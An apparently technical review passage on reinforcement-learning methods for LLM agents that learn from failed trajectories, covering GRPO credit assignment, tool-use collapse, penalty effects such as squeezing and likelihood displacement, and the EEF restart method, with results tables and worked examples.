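Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 39.0% by update 200, then fell to 26.6% by update 500. A comparison model trained without tools scored 35%. About 70% of the agent's rollouts called Python throughout training, but the share of calls that ran without an error fell from 69% in the first 200 updates to 48% afterwards. The number of calls per incorrect rollout rose from 1.1 to 2.0 between the two periods, while correct rollouts stayed at about 1.2.

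The extra calls were largely retries. The agent called the tool again in the next turn 89% of the time after a first call that failed, and 12% of the time after one that worked. If the final answer is wrong, every retry gets the same negative advantage as the original error, even a retry that fixes the code and runs correctly. Retries also make the rollout longer, which gives it more weight in the update.

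The study includes a direct test of this length effect. The net credit for using the tool is the sum of the advantages on all the tool-call tokens in a batch. With equal weight for every token, this sum was negative in 80.8% of batches. When recalculated for the same batches with equal weight for every rollout, it was negative in only 8.2%.

Net credit is an imperfect guide to what the model learns. Retries happen when an attempt is already going badly, so a correct method would also give many of them negative weights, and the other actions available at that point might deserve even lower weights. An experiment that changed the net credit provides better evidence of harm. When the net credit for a task's tool calls was negative, the researchers raised the advantage of every tool-call token by the same amount until the net credit reached zero. Removing this correction from their full method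 lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average maths accuracy from 33.2% to 30.3%.

### An agent that stopped calling its tool

Hu and colleagues saw a more complete failure when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve maths problems with Python. Under GRPO, the model stopped calling the tool within roughly 200 updates. FlashREINFORCE, their alternative, gives each rollout equal weight. They compared the two after 600 updates, with 128 rollouts per update for each method:

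| Training | Tool calls per rollout | AMC23 | Minerva | AIME25 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.00 | 51.2 | 32.3 | 7.5 | 30.3 |
| FlashREINFORCE | 3.25 | 60.6 | 28.8 | 21.7 | 37.0 |

GRPO did better on Minerva, one of the three maths tests, so losing the tool didn't always hurt accuracy. Not every model stops calling the tool, either. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B still made 1.19 calls per rollout after 800 updates with GRPO, though FlashREINFORCE again had more calls and higher accuracy.

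FlashREINFORCE uses one rollout for each of many tasks and subtracts the batch's mean reward. It then averages over the tokens within each rollout before averaging over the $B$ rollouts, so each token of rollout $i$ has the weight

$$\frac{R_i - \bar R}{B\,T_i}$$

before the correction for stale data. Imagine a batch with one success of 1,000 tokens and one failure of 3,000. The centred rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. If every token counts equally, the success contributes a total weight of +0.125 and the failure −0.375. With averaging inside each rollout, they contribute +0.25 and −0.25. The failure still counts against its actions, but its length no longer multiplies the blame.

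Hu and colleagues tested this choice by continuing to train a model in two ways, starting after 900 updates and running for about 150 more. When training averaged within each rollout, the model kept making about 4 tool calls per rollout. When training weighted every token equally, tool calls fell from 3.9 to 2.2 per rollout, and the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 19% to 45%.

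This doesn't fully explain what went wrong under GRPO, because the two methods differ in several ways. The group baseline probably wasn't the main problem. In a separate maths experiment without tools, Hu and colleagues combined a group baseline with the rest of the FlashREINFORCE recipe, and its accuracy stayed within half a point of the single-rollout version's.

When Hu and colleagues trained only on successes, the model also stopped calling the tool, so negative feedback in general wasn't the problem either. Its mean accuracy was 9.8% after 700 updates. When training also included failures, with the same penalty for every action, the model made 3.3 calls per rollout and scored 36.2%.

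### Sparing some of the tokens in a failure

Penalising every action equally also penalises sound ones, so one compromise is to penalise only part of each failed rollout. Hu and colleagues tested an optional filter that ranks tokens by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write next. The filter keeps the penalty only on the most uncertain tokens in failed rollouts and leaves successful rollouts unfiltered.

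There is some reason to think that mistakes happen where the model is uncertain. In failed terminal tasks by another model, 72% of the marked failure sites were above the 80th percentile of entropy for their rollout, compared with 20% for random stretches of the same length. But removing most of the penalty backfired when Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use Python:

| Share of each failure's tokens penalised | Best mean accuracy | Tool calls per rollout, updates 601–700 |
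|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 39.4 | 3.72 |
| 20% | 32.2 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 13.1 | 0.00 |

Exempting the most predictable 10% of tokens from the penalty improved scores, but the comparison uses the best score from each run, which tends to select checkpoints that did well by chance. Exempting 80% nearly eliminated tool use. In maths without tools, exempting 10% gave a one-point lead after 2,000 updates (37.9 against 36.9), but the lead was gone by 4,000.

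Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed a related filter in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR*. In failed rollouts, it removes the penalty from tokens to which the model gave a high probability. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter is meant to replace a protection that groups provide. In a group, successes and failures on the same task share many supporting tokens, and their updates partly cancel. With a single rollout, there are no other updates to cancel against.

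In ALFWorld, this method reached 86.3% success in new rooms with one rollout per task, compared with 76.8% for GRPO with eight. Its average maths score was a point lower than GRPO's, 35.3 against 36.3. FlashREINFORCE beat both without any token filter, scoring 96.5% in ALFWorld and 38.0 in maths, so single rollouts can work without protecting particular tokens. Part of its lead may come from differences in the training setup, since Hu and colleagues took the other scores from the earlier paper.

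Zhou, Li and Zeng (2026), in *Token-level Advantage Policy Optimization from Negative Feedback in Multi-Turn Agents*, apply an entropy filter to successes as well as failures. Their method, TAPO, starts with SFT on expert trajectories. The resulting agent attempts each task several times, and the trainer computes GRPO's advantages from whatever mix of successes and failures results, without having to pair each failure with a success as ETO does. The trainer then drops about half of the tokens, those with the lowest entropy, and adds a small amount of ordinary imitation of the successes.

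"Token-level" in the name refers to this selection, since all remaining tokens of a rollout still share one advantage. Zhou and colleagues also discard groups in which every rollout fails, where the advantage would have been zero anyway.

These are average scores for Qwen3-4B over five tests in WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 74.2 |
| DPO on pairs | 80.2 |
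| RFT, successes only | 84.4 |
| Fixed weights of +1 for successes and −1 for failures | 85.6 |
| TAPO | 89.4 |

Learning from failed trajectories didn't help in WebShop, where TAPO scored 81.9 and RFT scored 82.1. It helped in the other two environments, especially in ALFWorld with new rooms, where TAPO scored 94.6 and RFT scored 83.8.

The filter mattered here too. Without it, TAPO's average over WebShop and the new tasks in the other two environments fell from 87.0 to 83.6. But a stricter threshold that kept only about a fifth of the tokens lowered the average on the new ScienceWorld and ALFWorld tasks from 89.6 to 78.8, below the 85.5 without any filter. Hu and colleagues also found that a light filter helped and a severe one hurt. Entropy seems able to identify some tokens that don't need an update, but isn't precise enough to isolate the few that do.

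TAPO's rollouts come from the agent as it was after SFT, so they grow stale as training continues. The WebShop score peaked at 81.9 after three passes over the tasks and fell to 75.1 after six, which is consistent with stale rollouts being a problem. The best stopping point differed between environments, and the reported results use three passes for WebShop and five for ALFWorld.

### Rollouts that run out of time

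Some rollouts fail only because the agent reaches a limit on time, turns or tokens before submitting anything. The developers of DeepSWE, a 2025 coding agent that shares its name with the benchmark, recommend leaving these truncated rollouts out of the loss. An attempt that was going well is then not penalized for being unfinished.

Song, Huang and colleagues found the opposite with SWE-Master. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of its rollouts hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting its patch. Leaving these rollouts out of the loss caused the average reward to decline until training collapsed. One plausible reason is that training no longer penalized the agent for repeating work without submitting a patch.

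Penalising every truncated rollout as a failure was also wrong, because 24.3% of them had already solved the issue when the researchers tested their unfinished patches. The researchers therefore made the environment submit whatever code existed when time ran out. A working patch earned half the normal reward, and a broken one earned nothing. They excluded rollouts from the loss if the software container failed to start, since the agent hadn't caused that failure.

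With this scheme, training stayed stable and the 32-billion-parameter agent improved from 57.8% to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of excluding rollouts, because the new scheme also rewards patches that would otherwise have received no reward. Song, Huang and colleagues attribute the conflict with DeepSWE to different starting points. DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning and used simpler tasks, while SWE-Master had already been trained on long expert trajectories.

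## What lowering the probability of failed actions does to a model

Unlike a reward, a penalty doesn't show a model which action to take. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability that a penalised action loses moves to other actions. Most of it goes to those the model already favoured, which may also be mistakes. A penalty can also lower the probability of good actions that resemble the bad one. Penalties therefore work best on mistakes the model makes often, when it already gives a fair probability to a good alternative.

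### Where the lost probability goes

A language model gives each option $v$ a score $z_v$, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A negative update of size $\eta$ on the log-probability of option $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,\pi_v \ \text{ for every other option } v$$

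A positive update reverses the signs. Suppose the teapot agent is looking at three teapots, one too expensive, one too small and one that fits the instruction. The table shows its chance of clicking on each, in percent, before and after one update with $\eta = 1$:

| Teapot | Before | Penalise "too small" | Penalise "too expensive" | Penalise "right" | Reward "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too expensive | 60 | 81 | 44 | 71 | 41 |
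| Too small | 30 | 11 | 44 | 26 | 28 |
| Right | 10 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 31 |

Penalising the small teapot makes the agent much less likely to choose it. But the expensive teapot gains all the probability that the small one loses, and the right teapot ends up slightly less likely than before. Rewarding the right teapot triples its probability.

Real updates are much smaller, but they follow the same pattern. When a small penalty falls on option $y$, another option $v$ gains probability only if

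$$\pi_v > \sum_u \pi_u^2 - \pi_y$$

The sum is 0.46 here. Penalising the small teapot sets the threshold at 0.16, so the right teapot, at 0.10, falls below it and loses probability. Penalising the expensive teapot, the favourite, makes the threshold negative, so both alternatives gain probability. If the agent clicks on the right teapot but fails later, a uniform penalty also applies to that click. The threshold is then 0.36, and only the expensive teapot gains probability.

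When training penalises an option, that option always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains, while unlikely options tend to lose as well. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. The effect is strongest when the penalised option was already unlikely, which is common when the failures come from another model or an old dataset. *SPS* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where penalising very unlikely tokens makes a model's output less varied.

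Fresh attempts can correct the problem. After the first penalty, the agent clicks on the expensive teapot more often, fails, and gets a penalty for that too. The policy-gradient formula from the discussion of GRPO holds for any baseline $b$, so the average update is the same whether training only rewards successes ($b = 0$) or only penalises failures ($b = 1$). In the example, both versions raise the right teapot's logit by $0.09\eta$ on average and lower the other two by $0.06\eta$ and $0.03\eta$. With enough fresh attempts, a model could in theory learn from penalties alone, but training on a fixed set of failures leaves the new mistakes unpenalised.

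### Good actions that resemble bad ones

In a real model, the same parameters produce every action, so a penalty on one action also affects others. For a small update, penalising a bad action $a^-$ after history $h^-$ changes the log-probability of a good action $a^+$ after history $h^+$ by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid h^+) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid h^-)$$

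If the network processes the two situations in similar ways, the dot product is usually positive and the good action loses probability. Ren and Sutherland use handwritten digits to show the same effect when training raises a probability instead of lowering it. Training a network to label an image of a 4 correctly also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

DPO can make even the preferred text less likely, because its loss falls whenever the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts widens. If the log-probabilities drop from −10 and −12 to −14 and −20, the gap grows from 2 to 6 and the loss falls, although the model is now less likely to write either text.

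In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this "likelihood displacement" and showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

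The effect was strongest for pairs that the model represents in similar ways. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected text. Razin and colleagues measure similarity by

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding ordinary imitation of the preferred text. For agents, the riskiest pairs are probably those where the failed trajectory nearly matches the successful one. Under DPO, identical actions at the start of both trajectories cancel out, but actions that differ by a few words don't.

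Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a similar effect in GRPO. They gave small models maths problems, made a single update for each problem, and measured how much more likely the correct solutions became. Some became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. When they removed the penalties on wrong solutions, the likelihood of most of these correct solutions rose much more. The problem was worst when a wrong solution was nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format.

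However, removing all penalties lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 1.3%, and the agent that Hu and colleagues trained on successes alone stopped using its tool. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens that did the most damage to correct solutions. These tokens were often key reasoning steps, and reducing their penalty improved results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that call a search tool, and concludes that wrong responses do the most damage when they are unlikely or resemble correct ones.

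### The case for learning from wrong answers

Near-misses can also be the most useful examples. Hamdan and Yuret trained Mistral-7B on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark. Fine-tuning on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.3%, and adding 6,615 wrong answers as negative examples raised it to 81.2%. The largest gains came early, when going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than 1 point on average. They conclude that one more negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example during this phase.

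Plausible wrong answers to the same question worked best, but even unrelated text from another benchmark brought accuracy to about 70%. A few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret argue that training on them helps it use knowledge it already has. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on the value of near-misses by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

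However, this experiment doesn't test penalties. Hamdan and Yuret trained a second copy of the model to imitate wrong answers, then chose the option with the highest

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_{\text{right}}(a) - \log \pi_{\text{wrong}}(a)$$

Both copies learned by imitation, so squeezing and displacement couldn't affect the good model. The method isn't easy to use for writing text, and some of the gain may come from learning how wrong options are typically worded. The results show that failures contain useful information, but penalising them may not be the best way to use it.

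Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested penalties directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems with eight fresh attempts at each, and updated it on only the correct attempts, only the wrong ones, or both. The scores are the percentage of problems solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
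|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone came close to GRPO on the first attempt without reducing the number of problems the model could solve in 256. Training on successes alone did reduce it. With only eight attempts per problem, rewarding successes keeps reinforcing the few solutions that happened to come up, while penalising failures leaves the model free to try others. (AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between 50.0 and 53.3 is a single problem.)

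Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why the penalties did so little damage. One is that near-certain tokens, such as those that grammar requires, get small updates. By the formula above, a penalty lowers the logit of a token with 99% probability by only $0.01\eta$. The other is that the probability taken from penalized tokens moves to alternatives that were already fairly likely, which helps if the model is already good at the task.

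The result doesn't hold for every model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. Penalties alone improved the reward of a similar Qwen maths model, but less than using both kinds of example. They damaged the reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek model. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with penalties alone, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and it ended up writing garbled text. When trained on successes alone, the same model began guessing answers without working them out.

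Tang and colleagues got their best results on the Qwen maths model by giving successes half as much weight as failures. They also found that extra penalties on unlikely tokens made output less varied and extra penalties on confident mistakes made it more varied, as expected from the softmax arithmetic.

### A model that stopped closing its tool calls

The strongest evidence against penalties for agents comes from *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct examples of using tools, including a calendar and a mailbox, then trained it further in several ways. The control was trained only on more correct examples, while the other versions were also trained on pairs of a good and a bad action at the same point in a task. The bad actions included deleting an event without asking and creating the same event twice.

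In the first round, every version trained with penalties did worse than the control. They solved 36.6% to 78.6% of a set of harder office tasks, against 82.6% for the control. In an online shop that didn't appear in training, they solved 15.9% to 65.1% of tasks, against 80.3%. Two of the methods produced models that left out the closing tag in 29% to 68% of their tool calls. The loss on the penalised text fell to zero, so the damage wasn't visible in the training curves and appeared only when the models attempted new tasks.

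The model left calls unclosed mainly because the penalty covered each whole bad action, including the closing tag that good calls also need.

A scaling error made things worse. One of the methods, negative preference optimization (NPO), should prevent excessive penalties by giving a bad response $y$ the weight

$$w = -2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

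where $x$ is everything before the response. The weight starts at −1 and shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. But Kovalenko and Redchych had applied $\beta = 0.1$ to the average log-probability per token instead of the total. On that scale, the penalty shrinks to a tenth of its starting strength only when the average token has become about ten trillion times less likely. Training pushed the bad text down roughly that far.

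They fixed these errors, along with a poor choice of reference model, and limited the NPO penalty to the part of each bad action that differed from the good one. They did the same for unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of not writing each bad token. The success rates were then:

| Training | Familiar tasks | Harder office tasks | Unfamiliar shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples only | 99.4 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
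| Plus unlikelihood | 99.0 | 77.8 | 62.9 |
| Plus NPO | 99.0 | 77.4 | 71.3 |
| Plus DPO | 99.4 | 78.7 | 67.1 |

The penalties still didn't improve success on any of these tests, and success fell mostly where a bad action resembled a good one. For example, training penalised the model for handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. In the shop, success at adding several items to the cart fell from 96% to 30% under unlikelihood training.

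Penalties made the agent more careful about payments, cancellations and refunds in the shop. With DPO, it made 5 of these without confirmation, compared with 24 for the control. Penalising unnecessary refusals made the agent more willing to call tools. Used alone, those penalties raised success in the shop by 4 points, but the agent then tried to call a tool for most requests that no available tool could handle.

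The study used one small model for these comparisons, and programs generated most of the bad actions. Before the first round, fine-tuning had already made the average token of those actions about a thousand times less likely. Many of the penalties therefore fell on actions the model already rarely took, and squeezing is worst when the penalised action is unlikely. The result is good evidence against penalising a fixed list of mistakes, but weaker evidence against penalising failures the agent has just produced itself.

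### How the effect changes during training

A penalty may have a different effect early in training than it does later. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured this by collecting the fully trained model's answers to a set of test prompts. They then went back through earlier versions of the model and calculated

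$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the loss for imitating those final answers, and $\mathcal{L}$ is either the rewarding or the penalising part of the training loss. A positive $\delta$ means that this part was moving the model towards its final answers.

On prompts like those in training, most of DPO's effect came from the rewards. On related but new prompts, the rewards at first moved the model towards the answers it gave by the end of training, while the penalties moved it away from them. Later, the rewards and penalties switched directions. Removing the penalties early or the rewards late made the model worse, even though each was moving it away from those answers at the time. Each therefore seems to have kept the other from changing the model too much.

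In PPO and GRPO, the penalties pushed the model away from the final answers throughout training. Wang and colleagues suggest that this keeps the model trying alternatives. The evidence is indirect, because moving away from the final answers doesn't show that the model found better ones, but it is consistent with the greater variety that Zhu and colleagues saw when they trained only on failures.

Wang and colleagues then adjusted the strength of the penalties. For DPO, they shifted weight from the rewards to the penalties as training went on. For PPO and GRPO, they tried weakening the penalties periodically, keeping them at a fixed strength, or strengthening them as the model solved more tasks. The adjusted methods scored higher than the standard ones on tests of general helpfulness, maths and tool use.

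### Penalised text can reappear

A model may have to memorise a specific piece of text to avoid it reliably, and it can then use that memory in another context. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) showed this with random passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from 26 possibilities.

Roger first used DPO to teach Pythia-160M, a very small model, to avoid a list of passwords after the word "regular". He then trained it to write most of those passwords after the word "reverse". The remaining passwords appeared in training only as text to avoid. Even so, after "reverse", the model gave their tokens a probability of roughly 4.3%, about 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance.

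The effect is small and appeared only under special conditions. It disappeared when Roger left out the two cue words or didn't freeze half of the network during the first DPO phase. For some models, it also required that fewer than a quarter of the passwords appear only as text to avoid. Ordinary agent training is unlikely to meet all these conditions. Still, if a failed trajectory contains a leaked password or a working exploit, removing that text is safer than penalising it.

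### When a penalty is likely to help

Penalizing failures requires reliable failure labels, but success labels can be less reliable. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) studied programming problems with incomplete public tests. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes them all may be wrong too. Of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed, 21% were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 65% were wrong on the TACO benchmark.

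The NOPO method therefore never rewards a program for passing. It penalises failures with NPO and multiplies each penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed. If two of eight attempts pass, each failure gets a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, the failures get no penalty, because there is no sign that the model has a better alternative. Across five tests of coding, logic and maths, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 46.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after training with GRPO and 52.9% after training with NOPO. NOPO had a similar advantage with Qwen3-8B.

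NOPO's assumption doesn't always hold for software agents, because some test suites reject working code, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Training then penalizes an attempt that was entirely correct.

Even when an action is correctly labelled as a failure, the penalty needs to fall mainly on the mistake. Penalising a whole wrong maths solution may do little harm, because it can differ from a right one in most of its tokens. But a failed tool call may differ from a good one by a single argument, so penalising the whole call also discourages the correct format. Combining penalties with positive examples helps protect the parts that failed and good calls share.

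For penalties to help, the model also needs to make the mistake fairly often and have a reasonable chance of choosing something better. This is most likely on tasks it sometimes solves. On a task where it always fails, penalties mostly move it from one mistake to another, so the trainer has to find an example of a good action first.

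## Finding helpful actions in failed expert trajectories by restarting from them

A stronger model's failed attempt can contain good actions that a weaker policy never finds on its own. Lan and colleagues look for these actions with Exploring Expert Failures (EEF). They reset the environment to a state partway through the stronger model's attempt, let the weaker policy continue from there and check whether it succeeds. If it does, the stronger model's actions up to that point were probably useful. EEF doesn't require anyone to judge the actions by reading them, and it never penalises any.

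### How EEF works

1. The policy learns from the expert's successful trajectories by SFT.
2. The trainer picks $M$ evenly spaced states in each expert trajectory. From each state, the policy tries once to finish the task.
3. A success after a segment of expert actions counts as a sign that the segment helped. If the policy succeeds from one state but fails from the next, the segment between them counts as harmful, and the later state needs recovery.
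4. The trainer selects two kinds of state to learn from: the initial state, and the first state that needs recovery.
5. For each selected state, the trainer chooses the successful solution that uses the fewest expert actions.
6. The trainer masks everything before the selected state and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. The improved policy then explores again.

Suppose the selected state comes after action $s$, and the policy took over from the expert after action $k$. The training objective for that solution is

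$$J(\theta) = \sum_{j=s+1}^{k} \log \pi_\theta(a^{\text{expert}}_j \mid h_j) + \sum_{j>k} \log \pi_\theta(a^{\text{policy}}_j \mid h_j)$$

Actions included in the objective have a weight of +1, and all others have a weight of 0. The policy therefore learns both the expert's contribution and its own successful ending.

Restarts let the policy explore hard tasks in far fewer attempts. Suppose a task requires two unusual moves and the policy makes each 20% of the time. It solves the task from the beginning in 4% of attempts, so six attempts have a 22% chance of producing at least one success. A single restart from just after the expert's first move has a 20% chance of succeeding.

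### The teapot attempt, restarted from five states

In the invented teapot example, the expert searches, moves to the next page, clicks on a teapot that is too small, goes back and buys one that is too expensive. Imagine a policy that can recognise the right teapot when it sees it but rarely leaves the page in front of it. Restarting it might give these results:

| Restart point | What the policy does | Outcome |
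|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | Searches and buys from the first page | Failure |
| After the search | Buys from the first page | Failure |
| After moving to the next page | Buys the right teapot | Success |
| After clicking on the small teapot | Buys the small teapot | Failure |
| After going back | Buys the right teapot | Success |

For the initial state, the solution with the fewest expert actions is the search, the move to the next page and the policy's purchase. EEF trains on all three. Because of the failure after the click, EEF treats the small teapot's page as a state that needs recovery. From there, the best solution is for the expert to return to the list and the policy to make the purchase. EEF trains on those two actions and masks the misclick, which stays in the history.

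The expert's five actions end up with weights of +1, +1, 0, +1 and 0. These match the judgement of each action on its own, except that the two mistakes get zero weight rather than a negative weight.

What the policy learns depends on where the restarts fall. If the trainer had restarted the policy only from the beginning and after the fourth action, the shortest successful solution would have contained all four expert actions, and the policy would have learned the misclick along with the recovery from it. The policy can also learn idle actions, because a segment with one useful action and two pointless ones can still lead to success, and EEF gives all three the same weight.

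More restart points shorten the segments and reduce this problem. Expert trajectories in WebShop are short, so five restarts can test nearly every action. Those in ScienceWorld are about three times as long, so with five restarts each segment would cover roughly three actions.

### Results in WebShop and ScienceWorld

Lan and colleagues compared these methods on WebShop with 11,000 training tasks:

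| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SFT on all expert trajectories | 37.2% |
| NAT, failures labelled as failures | 37.2% |
| ETO, failures ranked below successes | 42.0% |
| SFT on expert successes | 46.4% |
| RFT, one attempt per task | 52.0% |
| RFT, six attempts per task | 53.6% |
| EEF | 58.4% |
| EEF, with failures from GPT-3.5 added | 62.0% |

GPT-4 itself solved 35.6% of the test tasks, so the student ended up well ahead of its main teacher. The failures from GPT-3.5 added another 3.6 points even though GPT-3.5 is the weaker expert. Under NAT, failures from a weak model did damage because the student imitated all of them. EEF can make use of poor trajectories more safely, since it takes expert actions only from solutions that ended in success. (The extra trajectories also bring extra restarts, which may account for some of the gain.)

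The EEF agent also made more use of "Next" and "Back", the two moves that the RFT agent often failed to make on tasks it couldn't solve. This is the best evidence that EEF worked for the intended reason, because more successes on easy tasks alone would probably not have changed how the agent navigates the shop.

EEF scored above 81 out of 100 in ScienceWorld and earned an average reward above 0.81 in WebShop. Lan and colleagues believed it was the first method to pass either mark. Those records are less impressive now, since plain RFT with a newer model did about as well in Zhou and colleagues' WebShop tests.

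Imitating every failed trajectory is sometimes less harmful than it was here. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter student solved 16.1% of terminal tasks after training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, and 15.4% after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. An 8-billion-parameter student solved only 3.5% after training on the failures, compared with 5.6% after training on the successes. *Terminal-World* (2026) also found that removing failed terminal runs from the training data hurt performance, as did penalising them. It attributes the value of these runs to harder tasks and richer examples of recovery. Terminal runs contain many routine steps worth copying, while a short shopping run may consist mostly of the choices that decided its outcome.

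### Unequal budgets and a small lead

EEF uses several simulations for each task in every round. Only RFT with six attempts has a similar budget, while ETO and ordinary RFT have fewer chances to explore. RFT with six attempts is therefore the fairest baseline, and EEF beat it by 4.8 points. Going from one attempt to six improved RFT by only 1.6 points, which suggests that a larger budget alone wouldn't have closed the gap. *FailForge* (2026), a later method for training coding agents, has a cleaner comparison. Each of its three ways of adding data gets exactly five extra teacher attempts per failed task and keeps only the first success.

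The lead of 4.8 points is also small for the size of the test. All the success rates are multiples of 0.4 points, which is consistent with a test of 250 tasks. If that is the size, EEF solved 12 more tasks than RFT with six attempts, and the standard error of each rate is about 3 points. The standard error of the difference would be about 4 points if the two results were independent, but it is probably somewhat smaller because both methods were tested on the same tasks.

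Reporting the best iteration inflates the results somewhat. If three iterations had the same true success rate and independent errors, the best score would overstate that rate by 2.6 points on average. Successive iterations of one agent aren't independent, so the real bias is probably smaller. The bias favours EEF and RFT over plain SFT, which has no later rounds to choose from, but it doesn't clearly favour EEF over RFT.

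ETO was also at a disadvantage because Song and colleagues designed it for graded rewards, but Lan and colleagues gave it only wins and losses, so it could not rank a near-miss above a worse purchase. GPT-4 failed most of the training tasks, and on those ETO could form a pair only if the agent succeeded. ETO reached 42.0% with this feedback and might have done better with WebShop's full reward.

### Whether NAT and ETO treat every failed action as negative

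Lan and colleagues say that NAT and ETO treat all the actions in a failed trajectory as negative. This is true of both methods, but in different senses.

ETO gives the actions in a failed trajectory a negative weight, except for opening actions shared with the paired trajectory, so the student may unlearn good actions. NAT labels the failed trajectory as negative but still trains the student to imitate every action in it, so the student may copy bad ones. In this comparison, NAT scored exactly the same as imitating all the trajectories without labels, so the label seems to have done little to prevent this.

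The criticism is fair in that neither method separates the good actions in a failure from the bad ones. EEF does, but it has to rerun the environment from the middle of each trajectory.

### How often a single restart misleads

EEF restarts the policy once from each state in each round, and one attempt says little about a success rate. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of success before a segment and $q$ its chance after. The probability that EEF marks the segment as harmful is

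$$P(\text{success before, failure after}) = p\,(1-q)$$

A harmless segment leaves the chance of success unchanged, so $q = p$. If that chance is 50%, EEF marks the segment as harmful a quarter of the time. Another quarter of the time, the policy fails when restarted before the segment and succeeds when restarted after it, which makes the segment look helpful.

| Chance of success before and after | Looks harmful | Looks helpful |
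|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10%, then 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 60%, then 20% | 48% | 8% |
| 20%, then 60% | 8% | 48% |
| 50%, then 0% | 50% | 0% |

EEF can miss even a fatal mistake half the time, as the last row shows. False alarms also add up over a trajectory. With five restart points and a constant 50% chance of success from each, the policy succeeds from one state and fails from the next at least once in 81% of trajectories. In half of all trajectories, a later restart then succeeds, which gives the trainer a false example of recovery.

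These mistakes do less damage in EEF than they would in a method that penalises the actions it flags. When EEF wrongly flags a segment, it only masks that segment in one training example, and the rest of the example still comes from a successful attempt. Wrongly crediting actions is worse, because the policy learns to imitate actions that contributed nothing or even made the task harder. EEF's preference for few expert actions limits how many of these enter the training data.

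The test is also most reliable on the tasks where EEF can help most. If the policy solves a task from the beginning 2% of the time, harmless segments look harmful in only about 2% of cases, so a success soon after a particular expert action is unlikely to be luck.

Repeating each restart would reduce the noise. *ATLaS* (2025) averages the results of $N$ continuations from each step and calls a step critical if the estimated value changes by more than 0.1 between consecutive steps. But at a success rate of 50%, it takes about 50 continuations per state to reduce the standard error of that difference to 0.1, which is still as large as the threshold.

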